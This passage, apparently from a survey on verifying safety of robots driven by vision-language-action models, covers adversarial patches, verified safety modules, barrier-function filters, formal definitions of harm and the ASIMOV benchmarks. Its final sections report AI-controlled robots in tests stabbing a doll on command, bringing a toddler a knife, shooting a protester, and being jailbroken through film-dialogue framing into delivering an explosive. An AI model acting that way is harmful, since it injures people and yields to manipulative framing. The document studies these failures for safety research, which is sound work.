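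Most of this evidence comes from one simulator, LIBERO, and from models trained on its tasks. It is unknown how often such patches would work in a kitchen that keeps changing. That uncertainty matters less for a proof, because a single counterexample refutes it.

### After the patch is gone

An adversarial patch can still cause a robot to fail its task after the patch is removed. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with OpenVLA-OFT in *Beyond Patch Removal*. With a patch in view throughout, success on a set of long tasks fell from 91% to 9%. When they removed the patch two seconds after it began to affect the robot's actions, the robot completed the task in 36% of attempts, compared with 96% after a random pattern.

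Large errors from any cause might explain this, so the team also added random errors of the same size to the robot's movements. The robot recovered in 90% of attempts, and in 87% when the errors always pushed in the same direction. The patch evidently led the robot into worse positions than errors of that size normally do. Wu and colleagues don't identify the mechanism, and they tested only one type of patch, which they inserted directly into the camera images.

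Every failure was a timeout, and no object left the workspace. A robot carrying a cup of hot tea might fail before the time limit, because two seconds of wrong movement are enough to spill the tea.

Responding quickly is therefore as important as detecting the patch. The team trained an adapter, a small addition to the model, to act correctly while a patch is in view. Switching it on 0.4 seconds after the patch took effect raised success on the long tasks from 7.7% to 47.4%, but switching it on after two seconds raised success to only 20.5%. A claim that a robot can withstand patches must include a worst-case reaction time, as the formula for separation distance does.

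### Which of the permitted movements

Strange instructions and adversarial patches do not enlarge the robot's reachable set R(t), which already allows for every possible command. They also can't break a limit that a safety filter enforces, provided the filter doesn't rely on the camera images that the patch corrupts. In this respect, the argument from physics holds even though nobody can specify the full set of inputs.

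However, R(t) contains many different movements, and the inputs determine which one the robot makes. Han and colleagues showed this on a real arm whose task was to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they brought a printed patch into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they brought it back. They don't report how many trials they ran. A stationary arm stays within every limit on speed and force, and so does one that delivers the wrong cup. Carrying hot tea to Maria takes much the same speeds and torques as carrying it to her three-year-old, and a word or a sticker can determine which one the robot does.

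## A small verified safety module around an unverified foundation model

Even if a word or a sticker can determine which movement a robot makes, engineers can still give the final decision to a component small enough to verify. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) do this in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*. In their design, called FEARL, a large model works out what the task requires and a tiny network chooses each movement. They then check the tiny network against every message the large model could send it. This directly tests premise 5, which concerns whether engineers can prove a robot safe for every output its model might give.

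### From a large model to a tiny one

The large model, or controller, receives the camera images and the instruction. It can be almost any network, and one version uses SmolVLA, a small open VLA model whose backbone has about 256 million parameters. The controller outputs a context vector z of 12 to 128 numbers, depending on the task. A final tanh function keeps each number between −1 and 1, so z lies in a known box for any image or instruction.

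The safety module receives z together with readings s from sensors that the engineers trust, such as 11 distances from a laser scanner. It has two layers of 32 units and picks the next action from a short list, such as turn left, turn right or drive forward. With SmolVLA as the controller, the module has about 2,000 parameters, and the backbone has roughly 125,000 times as many.

Each safety rule has the form

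if s is in R, then the module's action is not in U(R), for every z in the box

where R is a set of sensor readings and U(R) lists the actions that are forbidden there. Images and instructions reach the module only through z. A rule that holds for every z therefore holds for every image, instruction and adversarial patch, and would still hold if a random number generator replaced the controller. Nobody has to specify what a kitchen looks like or which sentences mean the same.

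To find where the rules hold, Corsi and colleagues extend ε-ProVe, a method from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). It tests 3,500 random points in a box of possible inputs (s and z together). If none breaks a rule, it certifies the box. If only some do, it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half, up to 20 cuts deep.

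At runtime, the robot carries out the module's action unchecked if its current input lies in a certified box. If the input lies outside every certified box, a safety filter checks the action against the rules.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

The team tested FEARL on a dot moving in a square, a wheeled Stretch 2 robot in a simulated room and a four-legged Unitree GO2 in a simulated outdoor area. The table gives averages over three training runs, first without the filter and then with it.

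| Task and controller | Trusted readings | Inputs certified | Task success | Episodes with a violation | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot in a square | Position | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 11 distances | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 distances | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | Position and heading | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

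The certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. Having no violations with a learned policy is impressive, but with SmolVLA the filter lowered task success by 12 points while preventing violations in fewer than 3% of episodes.

The indoor rules may explain part of this loss. The robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward, but it can't reverse. When it faces a flat wall, the rules forbid driving forward once the wall is about 19 centimetres away. A forward step covers up to 6 centimetres, so the robot can drive from 20 centimetres from the wall to 14. At that distance, one rule forbids turning left, another forbids turning right and both forbid driving forward, so the robot has no permitted action. A control barrier function is designed to avoid such dead ends, but the indoor rules cover only the next action.

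The team also ran a version on a real Stretch robot in an arena of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The robot had no collisions in 18 trials with the filter and collided in five of 18 (27.8%) without it. It reached its target in 61.1% of trials both with and without the filter. If the filter had no effect, a difference in collisions this large would occur only about one time in 20. However, zero collisions in 18 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate as high as about 15%. The filter replaced 7.8% of the actions on the real robot, far more than in any of the simulations.

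One failure supports separating safety from the task. The position tracker gave the controller a wrong location, so the robot could no longer locate its target. It still avoided obstacles because the safety rules used only the laser scanner.

### What the certificate guarantees

ε-ProVe samples points instead of bounding the network's output over the whole box, so its certificates are probabilistic. If n random points in a box are all safe, then

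confidence = 1 − Rⁿ

that at least a share R of the box is safe. With 3,500 points and R = 0.995, the confidence for a single box is almost 100%. But up to 0.5% of each certified box may still be unsafe, and the filter is switched off there. The rules therefore hold for nearly all combinations of sensor readings and context vectors, not for every one. The exceptions could matter if someone uses a patch to steer the context vector towards them.

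The certificate for the real robot is weaker. The team reduced the sample to 100 points per box and reported 97.6% confidence, again with at most 0.5% unsafe. By Marzari and colleagues' formula, 100 points give only 39% confidence for a single box, and reaching 97.6% would take about 744 points. Unless the extended method uses its samples differently, the reported confidence is too high.

Corsi and colleagues also derive a limit on how often the filtered robot breaks a rule:

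violation rate ≤ ρ × D × V

where ρ is the unsafe share allowed in the certified boxes (0.005), V is the certified share of all inputs, and D measures how concentrated the robot's actual inputs are. If they were spread evenly over the whole domain, D would be 1, and the limit for the custom indoor controller would be 0.39%. If they all fell within 1% of the domain, D would be at least 100 and the limit at least 39%.

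Real inputs are far more concentrated than that. The custom controller's module has 23 inputs. If each used only half of its range, the robot would visit about one eight-millionth of the domain, and the limit would be far above 100%. Three of the inputs encode which target to visit and take only a few fixed values, so strictly speaking D is infinite. The formula therefore gives no information about whether the robot is dangerous. The evidence that violations are rare comes from the tests.

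The certified share also poorly predicts how often a robot will need its filter. The SmolVLA version had more of its inputs certified than the custom version (91.2% against 78.9%), but the filter replaced its actions nine times as often. Laser readings spread evenly over the possible values would jump at random between zero and three metres from one ray to the next, and few rooms would produce such readings.

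Corsi and colleagues explain the filter's small effect on performance with a similar formula, which limits the loss to T × D × (1 − V) times the highest possible return, where T is the number of steps. For SmolVLA, with 500 steps, that limit is at least 44 times the highest possible return, so the small losses in three of the four tasks are also a test result and don't follow from the certificate.

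An exact verifier could remove the sampling error. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used one in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the work on which FEARL builds. They judged ε-ProVe insufficient for absolute correctness and rechecked every box it had approved with Marabou, a sound and complete verifier. Five of their policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but Marabou found unsafe inputs for all five. The exact checks took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy for a simple task, and the team skipped them for robot navigation. FEARL's safety module is smaller than many networks that tools in VNN-COMP verify or falsify within minutes, so an exact check seems feasible, although the module's inputs, up to 131, would make it harder.

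A simpler option is to leave the filter on at every step, since comparing an action with five rules takes almost no time. As long as some permitted action existed, the filter would block every forbidden one, whatever either network computed, so engineers would not need to verify the safety module.

Verifying the module can still be useful because some filters are slow and because verification shows a designer in advance where the policy is safe on its own. In the simpler of the two 2024 tasks, a filter with 1,000 rules slowed decisions by a factor of 31 to 40 when it was always on, and by 13 to 22 when it ran only outside the certified boxes. In robot navigation, the factors were 4.4 to 4.8 with the filter always on and 1.5 to 3.6 with it running only outside the boxes. Verifying the module therefore makes the robot faster and more predictable, but an always-on filter would enforce the rules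 more reliably.

### What the rules and sensors miss

Even with an exact certificate, the robot would be only as safe as its rules. One indoor rule forbids driving forward when the three middle rays all measure 20 centimetres or less. The rays are 18 degrees apart, so at that distance neighbouring rays are about 6 centimetres apart. A chair leg 4 centimetres wide can block only one of them, so the rule allows the robot to drive into it.

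The outdoor rules have a gap too. Near an edge of the area, they forbid driving forward if the robot's heading is within 45 degrees of straight out. If a robot right beside the edge is heading 50 degrees from straight out, the rules allow it to drive forward and leave the area.

Both gaps would be easy to close with better rules, but no proof about the safety module would have revealed them. The proof shows that the network follows the rules, but engineers still have to show that following the rules prevents collisions. For a stationary wall, they can do this with a short calculation using the step length, but a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second crosses a 20-centimetre threshold in an eighth of a second.

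The guarantee also depends on how the software processes the laser readings before they reach the module. On the real robot, it averages the last three to five scans, which arrive ten times a second. If someone steps in front of the robot and the true distance drops from 3 metres to 15 centimetres, a five-scan average is still 72 centimetres after four new scans. It falls below the threshold only with the fifth, up to half a second after the person appeared.

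If a ray returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance, 3 metres. A surface that reflects the laser away from the scanner, such as a glass door, could therefore look like free space. Recording zero would be safer, though the robot would make more unnecessary stops. The scanner also measures at only one height, so it can miss a table top or a person's outstretched arm. Corsi and colleagues say that the safety guarantees carry over to hardware if the sensors are properly calibrated, but even perfect calibration would not solve either of these detection problems.

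For the tea robot, a FEARL module could stop the wheeled base from driving into walls and cupboards, but it would be much harder to use for the arm. The module chooses the final action, so any information from the large model about gripping a cup would have to pass through a short context vector and 32 units. The module would also have to set every joint dozens of times a second. The published tests involve no grasping and at most four possible actions.

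### Barrier functions on vision-language-action models

For robot arms, researchers usually use a control barrier function to correct the movement that the VLA model outputs. The function takes obstacle positions as input, and most arms have no trusted sensor to measure them.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early filter of this kind, called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the one object in the scene that the arm is most likely to hit. A second network locates it in the image, and depth cameras measure its position. The software encloses the object and the robot's gripper in separate ellipsoids, and the filter keeps them apart. The correction itself takes about a third of a millisecond.

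AEGIS includes a theorem that the gripper will never hit the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the networks identify the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose it and the gripper. The software doesn't ensure complete enclosure, because it tries to remove errors by discarding the 20% of measured points furthest from the object's centre, which for a bottle may include the neck.

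In SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes on its own and in 68.9% with AEGIS. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles in front of the objects it needed. But nearly a third of the episodes with AEGIS still included a collision, despite the theorem.

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, and add that AEGIS doesn't protect the rest of the arm. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) test both explanations with a filter that can also protect the wrist and forearm, using five ellipsoids. In scenes with stationary obstacles, collisions occurred in 31.3% of episodes when the filter protected only the gripper, and in 25.2% when it also protected the wrist and forearm. When the filter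 was given the obstacle's exact shape and position, these rates were 21.9% and 14.4%.

Better perception would therefore help a lot, but it would not make the theorem apply to the robot. The theorem assumes that commands change continuously, whereas the filter updates them 20 times a second. The filter also only predicts how the forearm will move when the gripper does, and it leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. Some of the remaining collisions may be harmless, because the test counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves more than a millimetre, even if the arm never touches it.

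Agarwal and Raghunathan's full system also follows moving obstacles by tracking points in the camera image. Across six obstacle conditions, including a stationary one, it reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. In tests on a real robot, the arm touched the obstacle in three of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Agarwal and Raghunathan treat these reductions as empirical results and don't claim a guarantee for the deployed system.

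*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a filter that takes part of its information from the VLA model itself. A robot has to touch the object it is fetching, so a filter must not treat that object as an obstacle. KNOWS reads one of π0.5's attention heads, a component that weights parts of the image, to identify the object the model is about to approach. It treats every other object it has detected as an obstacle. With moving obstacles, KNOWS reduced the average collision rate over four sets of tasks from 76% to 27%. A filter that located the obstacle only at the start reduced it to 71%.

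This makes the filter fast and keeps it up to date, but it gives up the separation that FEARL provides. If an adversarial patch draws the model's attention to the wrong object, KNOWS may remove that object from its list of obstacles just as the arm moves towards it. When no object clearly stands out, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle, which is a sensible precaution.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier condition into the process that generates the action chunk. This could help with a weakness Agarwal and Raghunathan describe, that a model whose commands are corrected afterwards doesn't account for the corrections until its next chunk. But checking the condition still requires knowing the obstacle's position.

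A barrier function can't check whether that position is right, as Or (2026) points out in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin. Something blocks its view, so its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of free space, but an old map shows the aisle as clear. A filter that relies on the map lets the robot continue. The paper suggests allowing an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the evidence. That would restore the guarantee if engineers could list those states, but they can't list the ones that include a person the detector has missed.

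The filters also differ in what they do when they find no safe command. KNOWS makes an emergency stop, while Agarwal and Raghunathan's program carries out the VLA model's original command, so it provides no protection in those cases. For a fixed arm with nothing hot in its gripper, stopping is clearly better.

### Checkers that learn to predict failure

A learned checker is a second neural network that predicts, from the scene, the instruction and the proposed action chunk, whether the chunk will succeed. It needs no list of obstacles. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo et al., 2026) trains such a checker on about 1.2 million action chunks. The labels come from a critic, a network trained to estimate future reward, rather than from people. The critic scores each chunk, with a penalty for chunks shortly before a failure, and chunks with low scores are labeled invalid.

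At runtime, the checker can reject a chunk and have the VLA model generate another. After a fixed number of rejections, the robot carries out the rejected chunk with the best predicted score. The checker is off for the first 20 steps of each task.

In simulation, Pre-VLA raised the average success rate of a VLA model called RynnVLA-002 from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several action chunks brought no consistent gain, so the checker evidently selects better actions. But it is slow, raising the average time per step from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues measured task success, not collisions, so it is unclear how much safer the robot became.

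This process is called verification, but it proves nothing. In a separate test, the checker let through 2% of the invalid chunks. That figure measures only the checker's agreement with the critic, so a dangerous chunk that the critic scored highly would not count as an error. The checker and the VLA model also both rely on camera images, so a single patch could mislead both.

The table shows what each design relies on. The failure rates come from different tasks, so they are comparable only within a row.

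| Design | Where the state comes from | Failures without it | Failures with it | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEARL, indoor with SmolVLA | Laser scanner | 2.7% (violations) | 0% | Rules about single actions, for nearly all certified inputs |
| AEGIS | Vision-language model, object detector, depth cameras | 82.9% (collisions) | 31.1% | The gripper and one obstacle, if perception is correct |
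| KNOWS, moving obstacles | The VLA model's attention, object tracker, depth cameras | 76% (collisions) | 27% | The gripper and all detected obstacles, if perception is correct |
| Five-ellipsoid filter | Vision-language model, object detector, depth camera, image tracking | 65.6% (collisions) | 27.3% | Gripper, wrist and forearm, for a fixed obstacle and exact geometry |
| Pre-VLA | No separate state estimate | 69.2% (failed tasks) | 62.4% | Nothing |

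FEARL comes closest to premise 5, using a moving base, a handful of actions and a sensor that measures distance directly. The filters for arms keep the VLA model's skill but depend on other neural networks to find obstacles. A learned checker has the weakest guarantee, but it can be trained on any kind of failure for which there are examples, including those no laser scanner could measure, such as a glass placed too close to the edge of a table.

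## Safety requirements that depend on what objects and actions mean

Premise 4 of the argument from physics is that engineers can define harm in quantities that trusted sensors measure. Limits on speed and force do this well for collisions but badly for contextual requirements, because the same motion can be safe or harmful depending on facts outside the robot's measured state. For example, a laser scanner can measure how far a glass is from the edge of a table, but not whether that is too close. FEARL's rules use only sensor readings and actions, so they leave out such requirements.

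### A toy, a glass and a broken rib

Suppose the tea robot lowers a 300-gram object onto a hot hob. The robot is cooking if the object is a pan but starting a fire if it is a soft toy, even though the arm's positions, speeds and forces are the same. The robot needs to identify the object, which a camera can in principle show. This is a perception problem, so better sensors and networks help.

Better perception helps much less when a robot sets a glass down 3 centimetres from the edge of a table. The robot may identify and locate the glass exactly, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on what happens later, such as whether a toddler pulls at the tablecloth. To judge the placement, the robot must predict its consequences.

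Chest compressions push an adult's breastbone down about 5 centimetres, 100 to 120 times a minute, and often break ribs. They are the right treatment for someone whose heart has stopped, but an assault on a healthy person. A robot can tell these two people apart with a pulse sensor. However, some patients have signed an order refusing resuscitation. The stopped heart, the force and the broken ribs are the same with or without the order, so a better camera or forecast would not reveal what the patient wanted. A robot can learn a person's purpose or consent only if somebody provides that information.

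*AI Harness* (2026), a paper on run-time checks for AI agents, shows how such gaps limit any safety filter. Take all the safe states x that produce the same sensor reading y, and let S(x, a) be the set of responses to a proposed action a that keep the system safe from x. A filter that sees only y and a can work only if

some single response belongs to S(x, a) for every one of those states

If compressions are right for one patient and wrong for another who looks the same, no response suits both, so the filter needs another input, such as the medical record. The paper also considers harmful events that occur after the filter has acted and could not be predicted from the readings. More information about the earlier state does not help in these cases, and the action has to be safe under every disturbance in the assumed set. For example, the robot would have to put the glass where no likely tug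 at the tablecloth could make it fall.

One proposal is to define harm by comparing an action with its alternatives. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a stated default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm as the expected gain in utility if the AI had made a default decision instead. Suppose utility is 1 if the patient lives and 0 otherwise, and the default is to do nothing. Compressions on a patient whose heart has stopped then correctly count as harmless. But so do compressions on a healthy person who survives with broken ribs, because the utility ignores ribs. To include them, somebody has to decide how much a broken rib matters compared with a life. If a patient has refused resuscitation, survival still counts as a benefit unless the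 utility includes the patient's wishes. The definition makes the requirement precise enough to verify against a model of the world, but only after people have made these judgements.

### Young's information gap

Young, who proposes hardware limits on robots, argues that no specification can ever capture a concept such as harm completely. The argument treats the truth about whether something is harmful as a random variable O and the specification as a variable I. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is at the outset. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that for any external concept with some ambiguity or dependence on context, which the theorem expresses as H(O) > 0,

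I(O;I) < H(O)

I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I), where H(O|I) is the uncertainty that remains once the specification is known. The inequality I(O;I) < H(O) holds exactly when H(O|I) > 0, meaning the specification leaves some ambiguity. H(O) > 0 does not guarantee this. Suppose a drink is equally likely to be hot or cold, the person receiving it is equally likely to be an adult or a small child, and handing it over is harmful only if the drink is hot and the person is a child. Then H(O) is 0.81 bits. A specification based only on temperature removes 0.31 bits, but one based on both temperature and age removes all 0.81, so the inequality fails even though whether the handover is harmful depends on context.

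Young derives the result from the data processing inequality, by which processing data cannot add information about its source. This proves only that I(O;I) is at most H(O). Concluding that it is strictly less requires assuming that the specification cannot settle every case, which is the point in dispute. The assumption may well be true of harm, which Young observes medicine has not fully specified after millennia of effort. Young also suggests estimating H(O) from how often people disagree about realistic cases, and such a study would be better evidence than the theorem.

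Incomplete specifications can also be safe. In the drinks example, the specification that considers only temperature captures 38% of the information, but if it allows the robot to hand over only cold drinks, the robot never scalds a child. This specification forbids some harmless actions, such as handing Maria hot tea, much as an over-approximation of a reachable set includes some states the robot can't reach.

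Two related results reach similar conclusions from stronger assumptions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on the information that a safe reward function must contain about what people value. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a robot that learned it is bad to drop a kettle would learn nothing about dropping a saucepan. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that the rules of safety contain too much information for any feasible network to store, because many of them are independent and arbitrary, like statutes and taboos. Some household rules are arbitrary, such as which mug belongs to Maria, but serious injuries follow clearer patterns. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) gives US figures in which falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning are among the leading causes of preventable death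 at home.

Young (2025) makes a separate argument about computing time in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*. Young gives each ambiguous term two possible meanings and adds constraints on which meanings go together. For example, "helpful" might mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. With n terms there are 2ⁿ combinations, and Young proves that deciding whether any of them satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete. The proof rewrites a standard kind of logic puzzle as a question of this form.

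This result concerns the worst case. Twenty terms have about a million combinations, which a computer can try in seconds. Verifying neural networks is NP-complete too, yet the best tool settled 94% of the tasks in VNN-COMP 2026. In large, hard cases, a system that answers quickly cannot have checked its interpretation completely. Young accepts that approximate methods can work well in practice, but draws this conclusion without limiting it to such cases. A more serious difficulty for robots is that a consistent interpretation can still be wrong. A robot that took "hot" to mean "spicy" throughout its instructions might satisfy every constraint and still scald somebody.

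### Turning meaning into geometry

Safety filters need a region to avoid, and a language model can help to draw it. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter that stops an arm from carrying a cup of water over a laptop but lets it carry a dry sponge there. Cameras with depth sensors record the scene, and software groups the measured points into objects. It gives each object the closest label from a fixed list of categories. A large language model receives the labels and the name of the object in the gripper, and returns three kinds of constraint:

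- unsafe spatial relationships, such as "laptop, above", from a set of 12;
- objects near which the arm should move more cautiously;
- whether the gripper may rotate freely, which it may not with a full cup.

The software then turns each unsafe relationship into a shape. In the simplest case this is an ellipsoid with half-widths a, b and c, and the control barrier function is

h = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)² − 1

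where x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre. The function is negative inside the ellipsoid, so the filter keeps the gripper out. For "above", the software stretches the shape upwards beyond the arm's reach. Brunke and colleagues demonstrated the filter on a real arm, both under human control and with learned policies in a kitchen.

A geometric proof about this filter shows that the gripper stays outside the region if it starts outside and the arm carries out the commanded joint speeds. The proof assumes that the cameras saw the whole laptop, that the vision network labelled it correctly and that the language model listed every dangerous relationship. If the network labels a closed laptop "book" and the language model does not list carrying water over a book as dangerous, the filter has no region to keep the gripper out of, and the robot can spill water on the laptop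 even though the proof is correct.

Other filters let people state the constraint themselves. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), a language module translates people's free-form requests to a moving robot into predefined templates, while a perception module finds the objects and areas mentioned in the requests. In two of the three tasks in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), every constraint has the form "avoid the" followed by the name of an obstacle. Templates suit verification because engineers can examine each one in advance. But to handle a constraint like "Don't give hot tea to anyone who can't hold it", the system would need a suitable template and a way to tell who can hold a cup.

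### Learning what a spill looks like

Spills have no convenient shape, but people recognise them at once in a picture. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use this to build a filter without writing the failure down. They train a world model, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z and predicts how z changes after an action. A classifier then learns from labelled images to output a number ℓ(z) that is negative for failures, such as sweets scattered on a table. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability supplies the rest, with z in place of the physical state:

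V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of the average of V(z′) }

where z′ is the next state that the world model predicts. A negative V again means that the robot can no longer avoid a failure. One of their versions has 544 numbers in z, far too many for a grid, so the team approximates V with reinforcement learning.

The filter did not require anyone to define failure in coordinates, and it cut failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation-learned policy on its own. On a real arm, it corrected a human operator who was about to spill sweets from an open bag, and it worked with bags and backgrounds of unfamiliar colours.

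The mathematics gives less assurance than the original method, though, because it uses the average over disturbances instead of the worst case. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state with V = 0.6 or one with V = −0.4. The average is 0.1, so the filter allows the action even though it ends in a spill half the time. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the filter could instead use the worst of several sampled predictions, which would be more cautious but still wouldn't bound what can happen.

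Even an exact solution would prove only that z stays out of the learned failure set if the world model predicts correctly. The encoder, the predictor and the classifier are all unverified networks. Nakamura and colleagues state that the robot can be guaranteed to avoid failure only "in its representation of the world". *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate futures in situations its training data barely covers.

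*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what counts as a failure after training by supplying a picture of it. The software treats a state as a failure if the similarity between its representation and the picture's exceeds a calibrated threshold. A user could photograph a glass at the edge of a table to have the robot avoid such scenes. But whether a glass 5 centimetres further in still counts depends on a learned measure of similarity, and the proof would have to assume that this measure is correct.

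These filters go further than perception because their world model also predicts consequences. However, it predicts only a short time ahead, and only the kinds of consequences that appear in the training data. It can predict a spill that follows a jerk of the arm within a second or two, but not that a toddler may find the glass ten minutes later. Images also don't show whether a patient has refused chest compressions.

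### Written rules and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Developers also write safety rules in ordinary language and give them to the model. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) includes rules such as not pointing a knife at a person, and reports that lists of such rules, called constitutions, improved the models' agreement with human judgements of safety. A proof could show that the software always includes the rules in the model's input. But the model still has to recognise the knife, notice the person and follow the rule, and all of these depend on the unverified network that the rules are supposed to restrain.

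Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks measure how well models make such judgements. For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues used generative models to turn injury reports from US hospitals into written scenarios and short videos. Five people labelled each scenario and video. The benchmark also uses a set of images to test whether a model stays within the limits of a particular robot. The table gives results for leading models as of September 2025.

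| What the model has to judge | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Whether the injury would be severe | Same scenarios | 88.7% correct, same average |
| How an action would change the risk | Same scenarios | 74% correct, top models |
| How severe the injury would be after the action | Same scenarios | 66% correct, top models |
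| The last moment to prevent the injury | 287 videos | Within half a second in 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Which objects this robot can safely handle | 164 images | Limit violated in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models do best when they have a text description of what is in the scene, and worse when they have to predict what an action will do. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower with video than with text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last safe moment was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a child running at 3 metres per second to cover more than 2 metres.

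Some of the image tasks depend less on context than they seem to. In one, the robot may lift up to 10 kilograms with each arm, and the model has to pick out the objects the robot can lift. This requirement is physical, so although a model can only guess a weight from a picture, a force sensor in the wrist can measure it as soon as the arm begins to lift.

Jindal and colleagues also removed written scenarios from the benchmark when the raters had low consensus on them. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it discards the situations in which H(O|I) is probably largest. A perfect score would therefore not show how a model behaves where people disagree about what counts as harm.

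Newer versions test different abilities. ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, covers a model that directs a VLA model. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it tests whether the directing model enforces safety constraints, monitors its surroundings, judges what is physically feasible and asks people for clarification. Asking is the most promising of these for establishing purpose and consent, which observation alone cannot establish. In November, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts. That score is very high, but it covers only a sample of possible attacks, and an attacker needs only one request that works.

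Models that make safe choices in text may still act unsafely when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always safe in written versions. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't estimate how often it would happen in a home. The results show that a model can follow a rule in text but break it when controlling a robot because it misreads the scene.

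Misreading the scene explains less of the unsafe behaviour in RoboHarm, a test of real robot arms by the evaluation group Robocurve. The tester put bread, a knife and a baby doll on a table and told the robot to stab the thing that was not bread. *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to do so in 19 of 20 trials and succeeded in 17. The model had little trouble finding the doll. Stabbing a doll takes much the same movement as stabbing a loaf, so a speed limit could not prevent one while allowing the other. Nobody can injure a doll, so the trials don't settle what the model would do to a child. But the other four tasks included mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas no matter who is nearby. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) counts only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials with three models, and 20 of those came from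 one model on one task.

Models also differ in when they use force. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes a simulation in which a delivery robot with a gun came across a man attacking a warehouse worker. Gemini 4 Neon shot the man in two thirds of its 30 runs. In 21 of 30 runs of another scene, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance. Three other models never shot anyone. Most people would condemn shooting the protester but might disagree about shooting the attacker. A specification has to settle when force is allowed before anyone can verify that a robot complies.

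An explicit statement of purpose would help only if it were true. Scheffler, writing for the University of Pennsylvania, describes a test in which researchers got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device by framing their instructions as film dialogue. A robot that acts on declared purposes therefore needs a way to check who is speaking and what that person may authorise. Ordinary, verifiable software can do this with passwords and signed records. These checks can show that an authorised person made the request, but not that the person gave the real reason for it.

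### Restricting the setting

Engineers can often avoid these judgements by limiting where a robot works, what it handles and which tasks it accepts. This is the strongest reply in defence of premise 4, and industry already relies on such limits. Alt and colleagues note that most robots whose work involves contact currently need safety fences or similar equipment. Ambulance crews even use machines for chest compressions. A paramedic decides whether the patient needs them and straps the machine on, and the machine only has to press to the right depth at the right rate. The paramedic handles the contextual requirement, leaving the machine with only physical ones.

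Something similar can work for the glass. An object bumped to speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. With μ = 0.3, a glass knocked to 1 metre per second slides 17 centimetres, so a rule that keeps every glass at least 20 centimetres from the edge covers bumps of that strength. On a wet counter with μ = 0.1, the glass slides 51 centimetres and the rule fails. A raised rim around the counter would help in both cases. The table gives further examples, with illustrative figures.

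| Contextual requirement | Physical substitute | What the robot gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Put nothing flammable on a hot hob | Keep the gripper away from the hob whenever a thermometer there reads above 50°C | Cooking |
| Let no glass fall on anyone | Set glasses down at least 20 centimetres from any edge | Narrow shelves and small tables |
| Enter no private room without permission | Keep the wheels inside an area marked on a map | Errands to that room, even when invited |
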